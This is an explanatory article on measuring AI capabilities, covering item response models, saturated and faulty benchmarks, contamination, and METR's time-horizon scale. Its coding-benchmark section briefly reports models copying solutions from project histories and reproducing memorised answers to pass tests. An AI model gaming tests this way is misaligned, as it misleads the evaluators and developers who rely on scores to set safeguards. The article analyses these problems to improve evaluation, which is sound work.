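# Measuring an AI system's ability beyond its tests, and predicting sudden gains

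## What do a test score, a capability and a scale of difficulty mean for an AI system?

Capability evaluation is the measurement of what an AI system can do. Researchers, companies and governments mostly do this by giving the system a set of tasks, scoring its answers, and comparing the result with those of earlier systems or of people. The practice borrows heavily from human examinations, but it has two difficulties that schools rarely face. First, the strongest systems solve nearly everything on many tests, so those tests are too easy to show the limits of what the systems can do. Second, developers keep building new systems, and nobody can observe a system's abilities before it exists.

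### How a language model gets its abilities

Most of these systems have a language model at their core. A language model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The parameters start out random. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses in an explainer on emergent capabilities that programmers specify only this general procedure. They don't write in individual facts, such as that apples grow on trees. Developers find out what a finished model can do by testing it, which is a large part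 of why tests matter so much in this field.

The measure of performance during pre-training is the loss, the model's average error in predicting text. For a single word, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word, which is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Training compute, the usual measure of a model's scale, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and it grows with the size of the model and the amount of text. Loss falls smoothly and predictably as compute rises, but performance on particular tasks improves much less regularly. CSET gives the example of three-digit addition, which models did badly up to a certain scale and then suddenly did well. This is one of the cases behind the term "emergent abilities", a description that other researchers dispute.

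Training after pre-training adds a good deal to a model's abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes reinforcement learning as rewarding a model for desirable outputs and penalising it for undesirable ones, which makes the desirable kind more likely. The reward can come from human preferences or, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, from tasks whose answers can be checked as right or wrong, such as mathematics problems or computer code. Developers also train "reasoning systems", which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer and use more computing power each time they run. According to the report, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from model size alone. This complicates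 forecasting, because the smooth curve of loss against compute describes only pre-training.

### What goes into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and the score is the share answered correctly. Blind guessing earns 25% on average, so an analyst who wants zero to mean "no better than chance" has to rescale the scores, which turns a raw 80% into about 73%.

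The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on automated benchmarks in January 2026. The announcement, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes these benchmarks as a common measurement instrument that is useful when time or expertise is short but cannot meet every aim of an evaluation. A month later, NIST's *New Report* (2026) separated benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Many published scores blur this distinction. The two measures need different error margins, and two models can differ significantly on the first without differing significantly on the second. Generalized accuracy extends a result to more questions of the same sort, but does not justify extending it to harder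 ones.

A single test score depends on the system's capability, the difficulty of the tasks and the conditions of the test. Using that score to predict performance on harder tasks requires separating these three factors.

From here on, capability means what a system can do under the best conditions anyone could give it, as distinct from what it did on one occasion. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a similar philosophical definition, in which a system has the capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". It also distinguishes competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful display. A failed test is a failure of performance, so the system may still have the competence. *ECBD* (2024), a framework for designing benchmarks, notes that a benchmark can only measure a capability indirectly, by gathering evidence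 for it.

The conditions of the test include the instructions, the tools the system may use, the number of tries, and how long it may work on a problem. CSET points out that even a short instruction to "think step by step" can make a model much better at mathematical tasks with no further training, so a tester who leaves it out will understate what the model can do. Analysts sometimes handle this by keeping only the best result. The Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives each model a single score. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, notes that the index takes each model's maximum on a benchmark across the settings that testers have tried. This is sensible if the aim is to measure capability, but it covers only the settings somebody thought of. Finding better ones is called elicitation, and is a subject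 in itself.

The difficulty of a question for an AI system has to be estimated from test results, because question writers' labels are a doubtful guide to what a system will fail at. NIST estimated the difficulty of the GPQA Diamond questions from the answers of 22 leading language models. The estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' labels, which run from hard undergraduate level to expert level. Questions labelled "expert" had about the same median difficulty for the models as those labelled undergraduate level, while chemistry questions were harder for them than physics or biology questions. NIST suggests that either models and humans find different things hard or the labels were poor even for humans, and does not choose between these explanations.

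### The item response model

Psychologists had the same problem with human test-takers. Their answer, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* recounts, was item response theory, which separates a person's true ability from the difficulty of the test. An item response model is a formula that gives the chance of solving a task from the ability of the solver and the difficulty of the task. The simplest version goes back to the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch in 1960. Researchers now apply it to language models, for instance in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026), and it reads:

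$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})}}$$

Ability and difficulty are numbers on the same scale. When they are equal, the exponent is zero, $e^0$ is 1, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. So a task's difficulty is the ability at which a system solves it half the time. A system succeeds about 73% of the time when its ability is one unit above the task's difficulty, about 88% when it is two units above, and about 12% when it is two units below. The chance never quite reaches 0% or 100%.

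The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so a score alone is hard to interpret. Suppose system A has ability 2 and takes a test whose tasks all have difficulty 1, while system B has ability 5 and takes a test whose tasks all have difficulty 4. Both will score about 73%, although B is far stronger. The gap appears only when both attempt the same tasks. B would score about 98% on A's test, and A would score about 12% on B's.

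In practice, nobody knows these numbers beforehand. The analyst starts with a table of many systems' passes and failures on many tasks, and a program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best explain it. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimates the difficulty of its questions this way, with language models as the examinees. The systems need not all have attempted the same tasks, as long as their tasks overlap enough to link them.

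The zero of such a scale is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the differences between them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts whole benchmarks rather than single questions on one scale and sets the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test that is now easy. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of research and development tasks in computer science, sets it at the strength of one model, Kimi K2.7, and counts ten points to the unit. An ability of 20 can therefore be interpreted only if we know which scale it is on. Abilities and difficulties on the same scale can be compared directly. For example, the median task in *FrontierCS 2* is at about the level of the strongest agent tested, so that agent has less than an even chance on roughly half of the tasks.

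The simple formula assumes that every question separates strong systems from weak ones equally sharply, which is false for at least some data. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted item response models to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Within each benchmark, sharpness varied roughly tenfold, and statistical tests rejected the assumption of equal sharpness. (These benchmarks score safe behaviour rather than skill, but the statistical problem is the same.) Their preferred model multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty by a number specific to each question, called its discrimination. This makes the curve steeper or flatter, but a system whose ability equals a question's difficulty still has a 50% chance of answering it correctly.

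A more practical worry is the shortage of test-takers. Human exams can draw on thousands of people, whereas model evaluations have far more questions than models to answer them. To test how much this matters, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and fitted each half separately. On one benchmark, the 25 questions that looked sharpest in the first half kept only 28% of their apparent sharpness in the second. Extra statistical constraints raised the figure to 68%, which still gives little confidence in the estimate for any single question.

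A single scale also assumes that ability is one number. Ho and colleagues concede that this is "of course not the case" but keep the assumption for simplicity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the capabilities of current systems "jagged", meaning that the same system can excel on difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks. A single scale averages over this unevenness, so it can rank systems fairly well and still mislead about a particular skill, which is a problem if that skill is dangerous.

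### The present ceiling and the next system

With these terms in hand, the two difficulties from the beginning become two separate questions.

One problem is measuring how able a system is now, beyond the hardest task it has been given. Anyone with access can run the system again, but harder tasks are lacking. If a system has passed every question, the item response formula yields no finite best estimate of its ability, because a higher value always fits the perfect record slightly better. This is the mathematical form of the ceiling effect. The remedies involve finding harder problems, grading them reliably, and running the test well.

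The other question is whether the ability of the next system can be known beforehand. Forecasters can't run that system, so they must work from the results of smaller or earlier models, the planned training compute and any regularities that link the two. Even a very good measurement of today's model may help little if abilities arrive in jumps. Forecasters may be able to use a steady trend across models to predict the next score on a familiar benchmark, but not what the model will do on problems that no benchmark contains.

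Both questions matter in practice because developers tie safeguards to levels of capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities and sets two thresholds for each. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. "Critical", the upper threshold, also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. To place a model, staff first run automated tests with pass marks fixed in advance, and an internal advisory group then reviews the results. The group may order deeper investigation, but if the model scores below the pass marks, the group may instead conclude that the model has reached neither threshold and recommend no further action.

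Measurement error is harmful under this last rule because a model that crosses a threshold unnoticed doesn't trigger that threshold's safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges part of the problem in the same document, where it treats any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

The company has since acted on that uncertainty. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August 2026 that preliminary tests of a coming model, Astra, were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, although it had not yet classified the model. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra the first of its models to meet the Critical threshold. According to the company, the model, given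 suitable tools and access, can discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. The classification supported the earlier pause, but this case is weak evidence about how often models cross thresholds unnoticed, since an unnoticed crossing would leave no such record. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

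According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025. Several developers released models that year with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Most such measures are still voluntary, though a few regulatory regimes have begun to make some risk management practices legal requirements. Governments face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma", because making a rule too early may be ineffective or even harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

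Forecasts matter for the same reason. OpenAI's 2025 text calls for extra safeguards on models that have reached the Critical level or are "forecasted to reach" it. It also provides for testing partway through development if forecasts point to a severe risk. Without a usable forecast, a developer can learn that a model has reached the level only by testing it once it exists, when the safeguards for its development are already late.

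## Why can a test without hard problems not show how able a system is?

### The ceiling effect in numbers

Suppose two systems have abilities 4 and 7, and both take a test of 100 tasks of difficulty 0. By the item response formula, the weaker system solves each task with a probability of about 98.2% and the stronger with about 99.9%, so on average they get about 98 and 99.9 tasks right. The chance of a perfect score is the probability for one task raised to the 100th power, which is about 16% for the weaker system and 91% for the stronger. We therefore can't be sure from a perfect score which system took the test.

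Now give both systems 100 tasks of difficulty 6.

| | Ability 4 | Ability 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on 100 tasks of difficulty 0 | 98 | 99.9 |
| Chance of a perfect paper on those tasks | 16% | 91% |
| Average score on 100 tasks of difficulty 6 | 12 | 73 |

The systems are the same, but the gap between their scores has grown from under 2 tasks to about 61.

A perfect score on the easy test supports a lower bound on ability. A system of ability 3.5 would get all 100 tasks right only about 5% of the time, so the examiner can be fairly confident that the true ability is higher. But the score supports no upper bound, because the chance of a perfect score is about 99.5% at ability 10 and even higher above that. Adding more easy tasks hardly helps. A perfect score on 1,000 of them would raise the lower bound from about 3.5 to about 5.8, and raising it to 7 would take a perfect score on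 about 3,300.

Statisticians express this through the information in a task, which in this model equals p(1 − p), where p is the system's chance of solving the task. It is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half, and it shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. For the system of ability 7, a task of difficulty 6 carries about 0.2 units of information and a task of difficulty 0 about 0.0009, over 200 times less. The margin of error shrinks as information accumulates. With 100 of the harder tasks, the standard error of the ability estimate is about 0.23, while with 100 of the easy ones it is roughly 3.3, which is nearly half of the ability being estimated. (Information also vanishes when p is close to 0, so a very hard test is equally useless for comparing weak systems.)

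### How many benchmarks are saturated

To find out how often this happens to real tests, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined the top five models' scores on each of 60 text-based benchmarks, mostly ones that developers report at model releases or that researchers cite widely. They count a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level the benchmark appears to allow. If the scores bunch together well below that level, they call the benchmark stagnant, since a better kind of model may spread the scores out again. The definition doesn't depend on human performance, so a benchmark on which all the top models outperform people is not saturated if their scores still differ measurably.

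To turn this into a number, the study compares the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, with the statistical uncertainty of that gap, SE:

$$\text{saturation index} = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}$$

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its uncertainty and close to 0 when the gap is large. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, the study's threshold for high saturation, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

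The figure of 29 is less reliable than it looks. Benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and to stop the largest from dominating, the study calculates uncertainty as if each test had only the square root of its number of questions. Suppose the best model gets 90% and the fifth-best 88% on a test of 1,000 questions. The study's method gives a saturation index of about 0.94, which is very high. If all 1,000 questions counted, the index would be about 0.13, which is low. Akhtar and colleagues checked this choice and found that it barely changed the ranking of the benchmarks, but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. The index also takes the best observed score as the benchmark's ceiling, so it can be high when all the leading models do badly. It's safer to read "nearly half" as the share of benchmarks that poorly separated the leading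 models, and some of those benchmarks may be stagnant.

The share of benchmarks that were saturated rose with age, from 42.9% of those less than two years old to 54.5% of those older than five years, though the trend was not statistically significant. Tests with more questions were less saturated, but this partly results from how the index is calculated, because a larger test has less uncertainty.

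The results on protective measures are mixed. Benchmarks written or selected by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, and a few, such as ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, still separated the leading systems after long exposure. But the types of benchmark differed a good deal in age, with crowdsourced ones older on average, so the study can't fully separate the effect of expertise from that of age. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference. The paper gives this as a reason not to rely on secrecy, but its sample contained only four private benchmarks, too few to detect anything except a very large effect. The study also found no meaningful difference between multiple-choice and open-ended answers, a firmer result because it compared 28 benchmarks with 31 of similar age.

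If a test is sound and covers a clearly defined skill, saturation may mean that the many models scoring near the top have mastered that skill. But scores can also level off because of faults in the test.

### What an answer key can contain

People write the answer key for a conventional benchmark, so it contains only what they already know. A system that could answer questions beyond human knowledge would earn no extra marks.

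Errors in the answer key lower the limit further. If 10% of the recorded answers are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores about 90%. A system that scores higher must have matched some of the wrong answers by luck, by making the same mistakes as the question writers, or by having seen the key.

Even expert-written tests contain many such errors. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of original mathematics problems, written and vetted by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. In June 2026 Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 123 problems in the main set and removed 5. In Tier 4, a separate set of exceptionally difficult problems, it corrected 12 and removed 7, so errors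 had affected 19 of the original 50 problems, or 38%.

The corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's announcement by the news aggregator backlist. We would expect this if the faulty problems had lowered all strong models' scores about equally. In that case, the errors would distort estimates of how close a model is to the maximum score, but not comparisons between models. There is also a conflict of interest, because OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

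### Coding tests and contamination

OpenAI's two audits of coding benchmarks in 2026 show how marking errors and leaked answers can distort the same score. SWE-bench, which dates from 2023, consists of real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A system receives a description of the problem and the unrepaired code, and must write its own repair. Tests from the project's original repair, which are hidden from the system, decide whether it passes. In 2024 OpenAI had each of 1,699 tasks reviewed by three software engineers and kept 500 that seemed sound. These became SWE-bench Verified, a standard measure in the industry.

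By early 2026 progress on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigates whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. The company had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. Most often, the tests required implementation details that the task description didn't mention. One task, for example, could be passed only with a function named `get_annotation`, although a correct repair could use any name or do without such a function. Other tests checked for features that the description had left out.

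Those 138 tasks were the ones most likely to be faulty, so the 59.4% does not apply to the other 362. The tasks found faulty number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. A system that failed only those would score about 84%. The best score was 80.9%, so almost no room was left for honest improvement, even though about a fifth of the benchmark was still unsolved.

Models still passed some of the faulty tasks, which led OpenAI to the second problem, contamination, which is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled roughly which later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic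 and Google, over as many as 15 turns per task. All three reproduced details of original repairs or task descriptions, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks. OpenAI also reports signs that such exposure raises the chance of success, but does not estimate how many points it added to scores.

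Because of the ceiling effect, a perfect score on easy tasks establishes only a lower bound on a system's ability. If the test is contaminated and the system memorized the answers instead of working them out, the score doesn't establish even that.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew that recommendation later in 2026. The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a panel of five engineers per task judged 249 broken. Some had overly strict tests or incomplete descriptions, as in SWE-bench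 Verified, and some gave misleading instructions. Others had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass, which raises scores instead of lowering them.

The score of 80.3% is itself suspicious. By either count, about a quarter of the benchmark's tasks had serious faults, even excluding those whose main fault was lax testing. To score above 80%, a model had to pass some of these faulty tasks, perhaps by guessing what the tests required and perhaps by less legitimate means. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

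### Humanity's Last Exam

The most ambitious attempt to write questions hard enough to challenge the best models is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, and Scale AI, a data company. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) presented the test as a response to older ones such as MMLU, a broad academic benchmark on which the best models were scoring above 90%. Its 2,500 public questions cover more than a hundred subjects, and about 41% of the questions are in mathematics. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to the test. One question asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in hummingbirds supports. Every question must have a short answer that is known in advance and that a program can mark.

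To make the test hard, the organisers had contributors first put each question to several leading models, and rejected it if the models could answer it. A multiple-choice question passed if the models on average did worse than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed. Experts with graduate degrees then reviewed these in two rounds, and 2,500 of the questions became the public test. The best submissions received prizes from a $500,000 fund.

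The early scores were therefore low largely because of how the questions were selected. When the test came out, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6%. Blind guessing on just the multiple-choice questions, which make up 24% of the test and have five or more options each, could earn a score of nearly 5%. Phan and colleagues say the low scores are "partially by design" and warn against reading much into small changes near zero.

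The selection also affects how scores later rise. The filter selected for gaps in particular models' knowledge, so a new model with different gaps may score higher without being more able. Real gains can also look dramatic, because all the questions start out beyond the models' reach. In the worked example above, moving from ability 4 to ability 7 raised the score on hard tasks from 12% to 73%.

Filtering out questions that models answer correctly also raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose that contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong recorded answer, and that the models can answer 80% of the sound questions and never give one of the wrong recorded answers. The filter removes 760 of the 950 sound questions and keeps all 50 faulty ones, because the models appear to fail on them. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. If the models could answer 95%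 of the sound questions, about half of the remaining questions would be faulty. Expert review can remove some of the faulty questions afterwards, but the test depends more on that review as models improve.

Outside audits suggest that the review of Humanity's Last Exam missed many errors. FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for scientific research, examined the biology and chemistry questions with human experts and AI tools. It concluded that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading, based on published research. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

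Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the whole test in *HLE-Verified*. Outside specialists judged each question and answer, several leading models each attempted every question eight times to reveal disagreements with the key, and in-house experts made the final decisions. They accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and could not settle the validity of the remaining 689. The three quarters not accepted unchanged did not necessarily have wrong answers, since the "uncertain" group may well include sound questions and the researchers also recorded defects in the explanations that accompany the answers. The effects on scores are more informative. Eight models gained on average 7 to 10 percentage points on the revised test, and 30 to 40 points on the questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. If those questions account for the whole gain, they make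 up between about a sixth and a third of the test, a range that includes FutureHouse's figure for biology and chemistry.

I would not treat the revised key as final either.

Zhai and colleagues used the models' attempts as evidence, which may have biased some repairs towards answers that models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions. Zhai and colleagues also work for Alibaba, which develops its own models.

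Later models have done better on the original test. In January 2026 the organisers and the HLE Contributors Consortium published a version of the paper in *Nature*. That version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 21.6% and GPT-5 at 25.3%. Both models came out after the questions became public, so their developers had access to the questions. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so its score is little evidence of what the strongest systems of late 2026 can do. In the 2025 preprint, Phan and colleagues wrote that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of that year. They also cautioned that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with known answers, but would not by itself suggest an ability to do independent research.

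### Can one always write harder questions?

When a test becomes too easy, somebody can in principle write a harder one. In the worked example, 100 tasks of difficulty 6 were enough to separate two systems that the easy test could not. In practice, though, writing a harder test takes expertise, money and time.

Whoever writes a hard question has to know the answer, and somebody else has to be able to check it. Fewer people can do either as the questions get harder. Zhai and colleagues left 689 questions unresolved, partly because the team lacked the specialist knowledge to settle them. Checking also takes a lot of work. The original selection for SWE-bench Verified took about 5,100 individual reviews and still let dozens of faulty tasks through. The 2026 audit added at least 828 more reviews, on just 138 tasks.

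Models keep improving while new tests are being written. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified 18 months after its release, and models' scores on SWE-bench Pro rose most of the way to the maximum in eight months. The strongest systems have since solved nearly all of FrontierMath's Tier 4, and METR, an evaluation organisation that rates systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, has run short of tasks that are long enough. A replacement test that takes a year to write and check may be close to saturation soon after it appears. Until it is ready, developers who tie safeguards to test results have only a lower bound on a system's ability.

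Hard problems can be made easier to write and check. For some problems, the writer can start from the answer, for example by multiplying two large prime numbers and asking for the factors, which may be extremely hard to recover. But few of the skills that matter can be tested this way. AI systems can also help with the checking. OpenAI argues that flaws are now easier to find than they were even a short time ago, because models can inspect tests and attempted solutions in great depth. In its own audit, though, the AI-assisted review found 49 fewer broken tasks than the engineers did, and missed more than half of the cases in which lax testing was the main fault. The company now favours tests that experienced developers write for the purpose, which should reduce both contamination and faulty marking, though each task costs more.

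All of these measures still rely on an answer key, so they can only test a system on problems that somebody has already solved. Evaluators can go further by setting unsolved problems, but then they need another way to tell whether an answer is right.

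## Can one scale follow a system past the top of any single test?

When a harder benchmark replaces a saturated one, the record of progress breaks, because nobody can directly compare 30% on the new test with 95% on the old one. Researchers have tried to fix this by placing many tests on a single scale. METR ranks tasks by how long they take skilled people, while Epoch AI infers each benchmark's difficulty from the scores of the systems that took it. Either method can measure a system that scores near the top of most individual tests, but it is less clear how well they work once a system scores near the top of all of them.

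### Human working time as a measure of difficulty

When METR introduced its measure in March 2025, no benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* recounts. The easiest set held 66 single-step software tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. The hardest, RE-Bench, held problems on which most experts can make progress in 8 hours. METR ranked all the tasks by how long they take people, presuming that a one-hour task is harder than a one-minute task.

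METR's next version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, broadly in software engineering, such as writing a function or training a classifier. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe the procedure in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Software engineers make timed attempts at each task, typically about four per task. A program marks the results, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times (an average on a logarithmic scale, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average). For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid times, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. The AI system then attempts each task several times without help, with the same instructions and automatic marking. The time the AI takes doesn't count.

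METR then fits a curve for each system:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\,\log_2 t$$

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. This is the item response formula with human time in place of difficulty. The number a rises with the system's ability, and b is how much the log-odds fall each time task length doubles. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.5, and the 80% horizon is the value at which p is 0.8.

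Suppose a system has these results:

| Human time | Success rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 92% | 2.4 |
| 16 minutes | 77% | 1.2 |
| 64 minutes | 50% | 0 |
| 256 minutes | 23% | −1.2 |

The log-odds fall by 1.2 for every fourfold increase in length, which is two doublings, so b is 0.6. The 50% horizon is 64 minutes. At 80% success the log-odds are 1.39, and raising them from 0 to 1.39 takes 1.39 / 0.6, or about 2.3, halvings of task length. The 80% horizon is therefore about 13 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon.

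A system with a horizon of 64 minutes fails half of the tasks of that length and still solves nearly a quarter of those four times as long. The horizon therefore doesn't mean that the system can work for about an hour, or that it handles every task up to that length. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% bar doesn't measure reliable performance. That is a fair complaint about how people read the headline figure, but the same fitted curve gives a horizon for any success rate, and METR also publishes the 80% horizon.

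### Running out of long tasks

To locate the 50% point, evaluators need some tasks that the system usually solves and some that it usually fails. Most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had already measured. The new values generally lay within the old confidence intervals, so the scale stayed consistent after the suite changed, in the range where it had plenty of tasks.

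Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the following month, was near the end of that range. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was released only two months earlier. But the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence for an upper limit on its ability. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration might have been real or a statistical artefact.

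The worked example shows why the interval is so wide. Suppose a stronger system solves 77% of the 256-minute tasks, the longest in the suite. Its 50% horizon is then longer than any task in the suite, and the estimate depends on how fast success falls with task length. The horizon is about 17 hours if b is 0.6, as before, but about 11 hours if b is 0.9 and about 34 if b is 0.4. Short tasks do little to narrow this range. The system would solve about 97% of the 4-minute tasks if b is 0.4 and 99.9% if b is 0.9, a difference that a few careless slips could explain.

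Claude Mythos Preview, also from Anthropic, reached the limit of what the suite could measure in May. METR estimated its horizon only as at least 16 hours, and Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* noted METR's caution that measurements at that level are noisy. The suite included tasks of up to about 30 hours, but evidently too few long ones to show where the model's success rate dropped below one half.

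Marcus points out that this ceiling exists only at the 50% level. On the chart, Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success was about 4 hours, well within the range of task lengths, so requiring a higher success rate lets the same suite measure stronger systems. But with enough broken tasks in the suite, a horizon at 95% success would reflect those tasks' faults more than the system's ability.

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but timing people on them takes a lot of skilled labour. At about four attempts per task, METR would need some 160 hours of work to get a human time for a task that takes a person a 40-hour week, and more if some people fail. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that tasks of a week or a month may not follow the present pattern, in which difficulty for AI systems rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. If difficulty hardly increased beyond some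 length, a small gain in ability would lengthen the horizon enormously. If it increased faster than it does now, a large gain would barely lengthen it.

### METR's update of November 2026

METR extended the scale on 20 November 2026 in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review.

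On the new scale, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the length of tasks the leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length grows about tenfold in a year, compared with eightfold at the earlier rate of one doubling every four months.

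Both figures depend on how accurately METR estimates the time people would need for the tasks. If its estimates for the longest tasks were all double the true times, the horizons of the newest systems would be about half as long as reported, while those of older systems, which depend on shorter tasks, would hardly change. The horizon would then double 2.3 times in a year instead of 3.3, and the doubling time would be about 5 months instead of 3.6. The trend would still be exponential, but without the recent speed-up.

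An outside analysis of METR's data puts numbers on related errors. METR's method treats each human time as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, instead carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. Confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14%. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so that 12 hours could really be 5 or 28. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. (People who would have needed longest are presumably among those who fail, so an average over successes makes tasks look shorter than they are.)

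Doubling times, by contrast, moved by less than 10% in every variation. This is because an error that changes every human time by the same factor changes every horizon by that factor too, so the ratio between an old horizon and a new one stays the same. An error that affects only the long tasks doesn't cancel out. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which the public data can't rule out. In that case, the recorded times for long tasks are too short relative to the others, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

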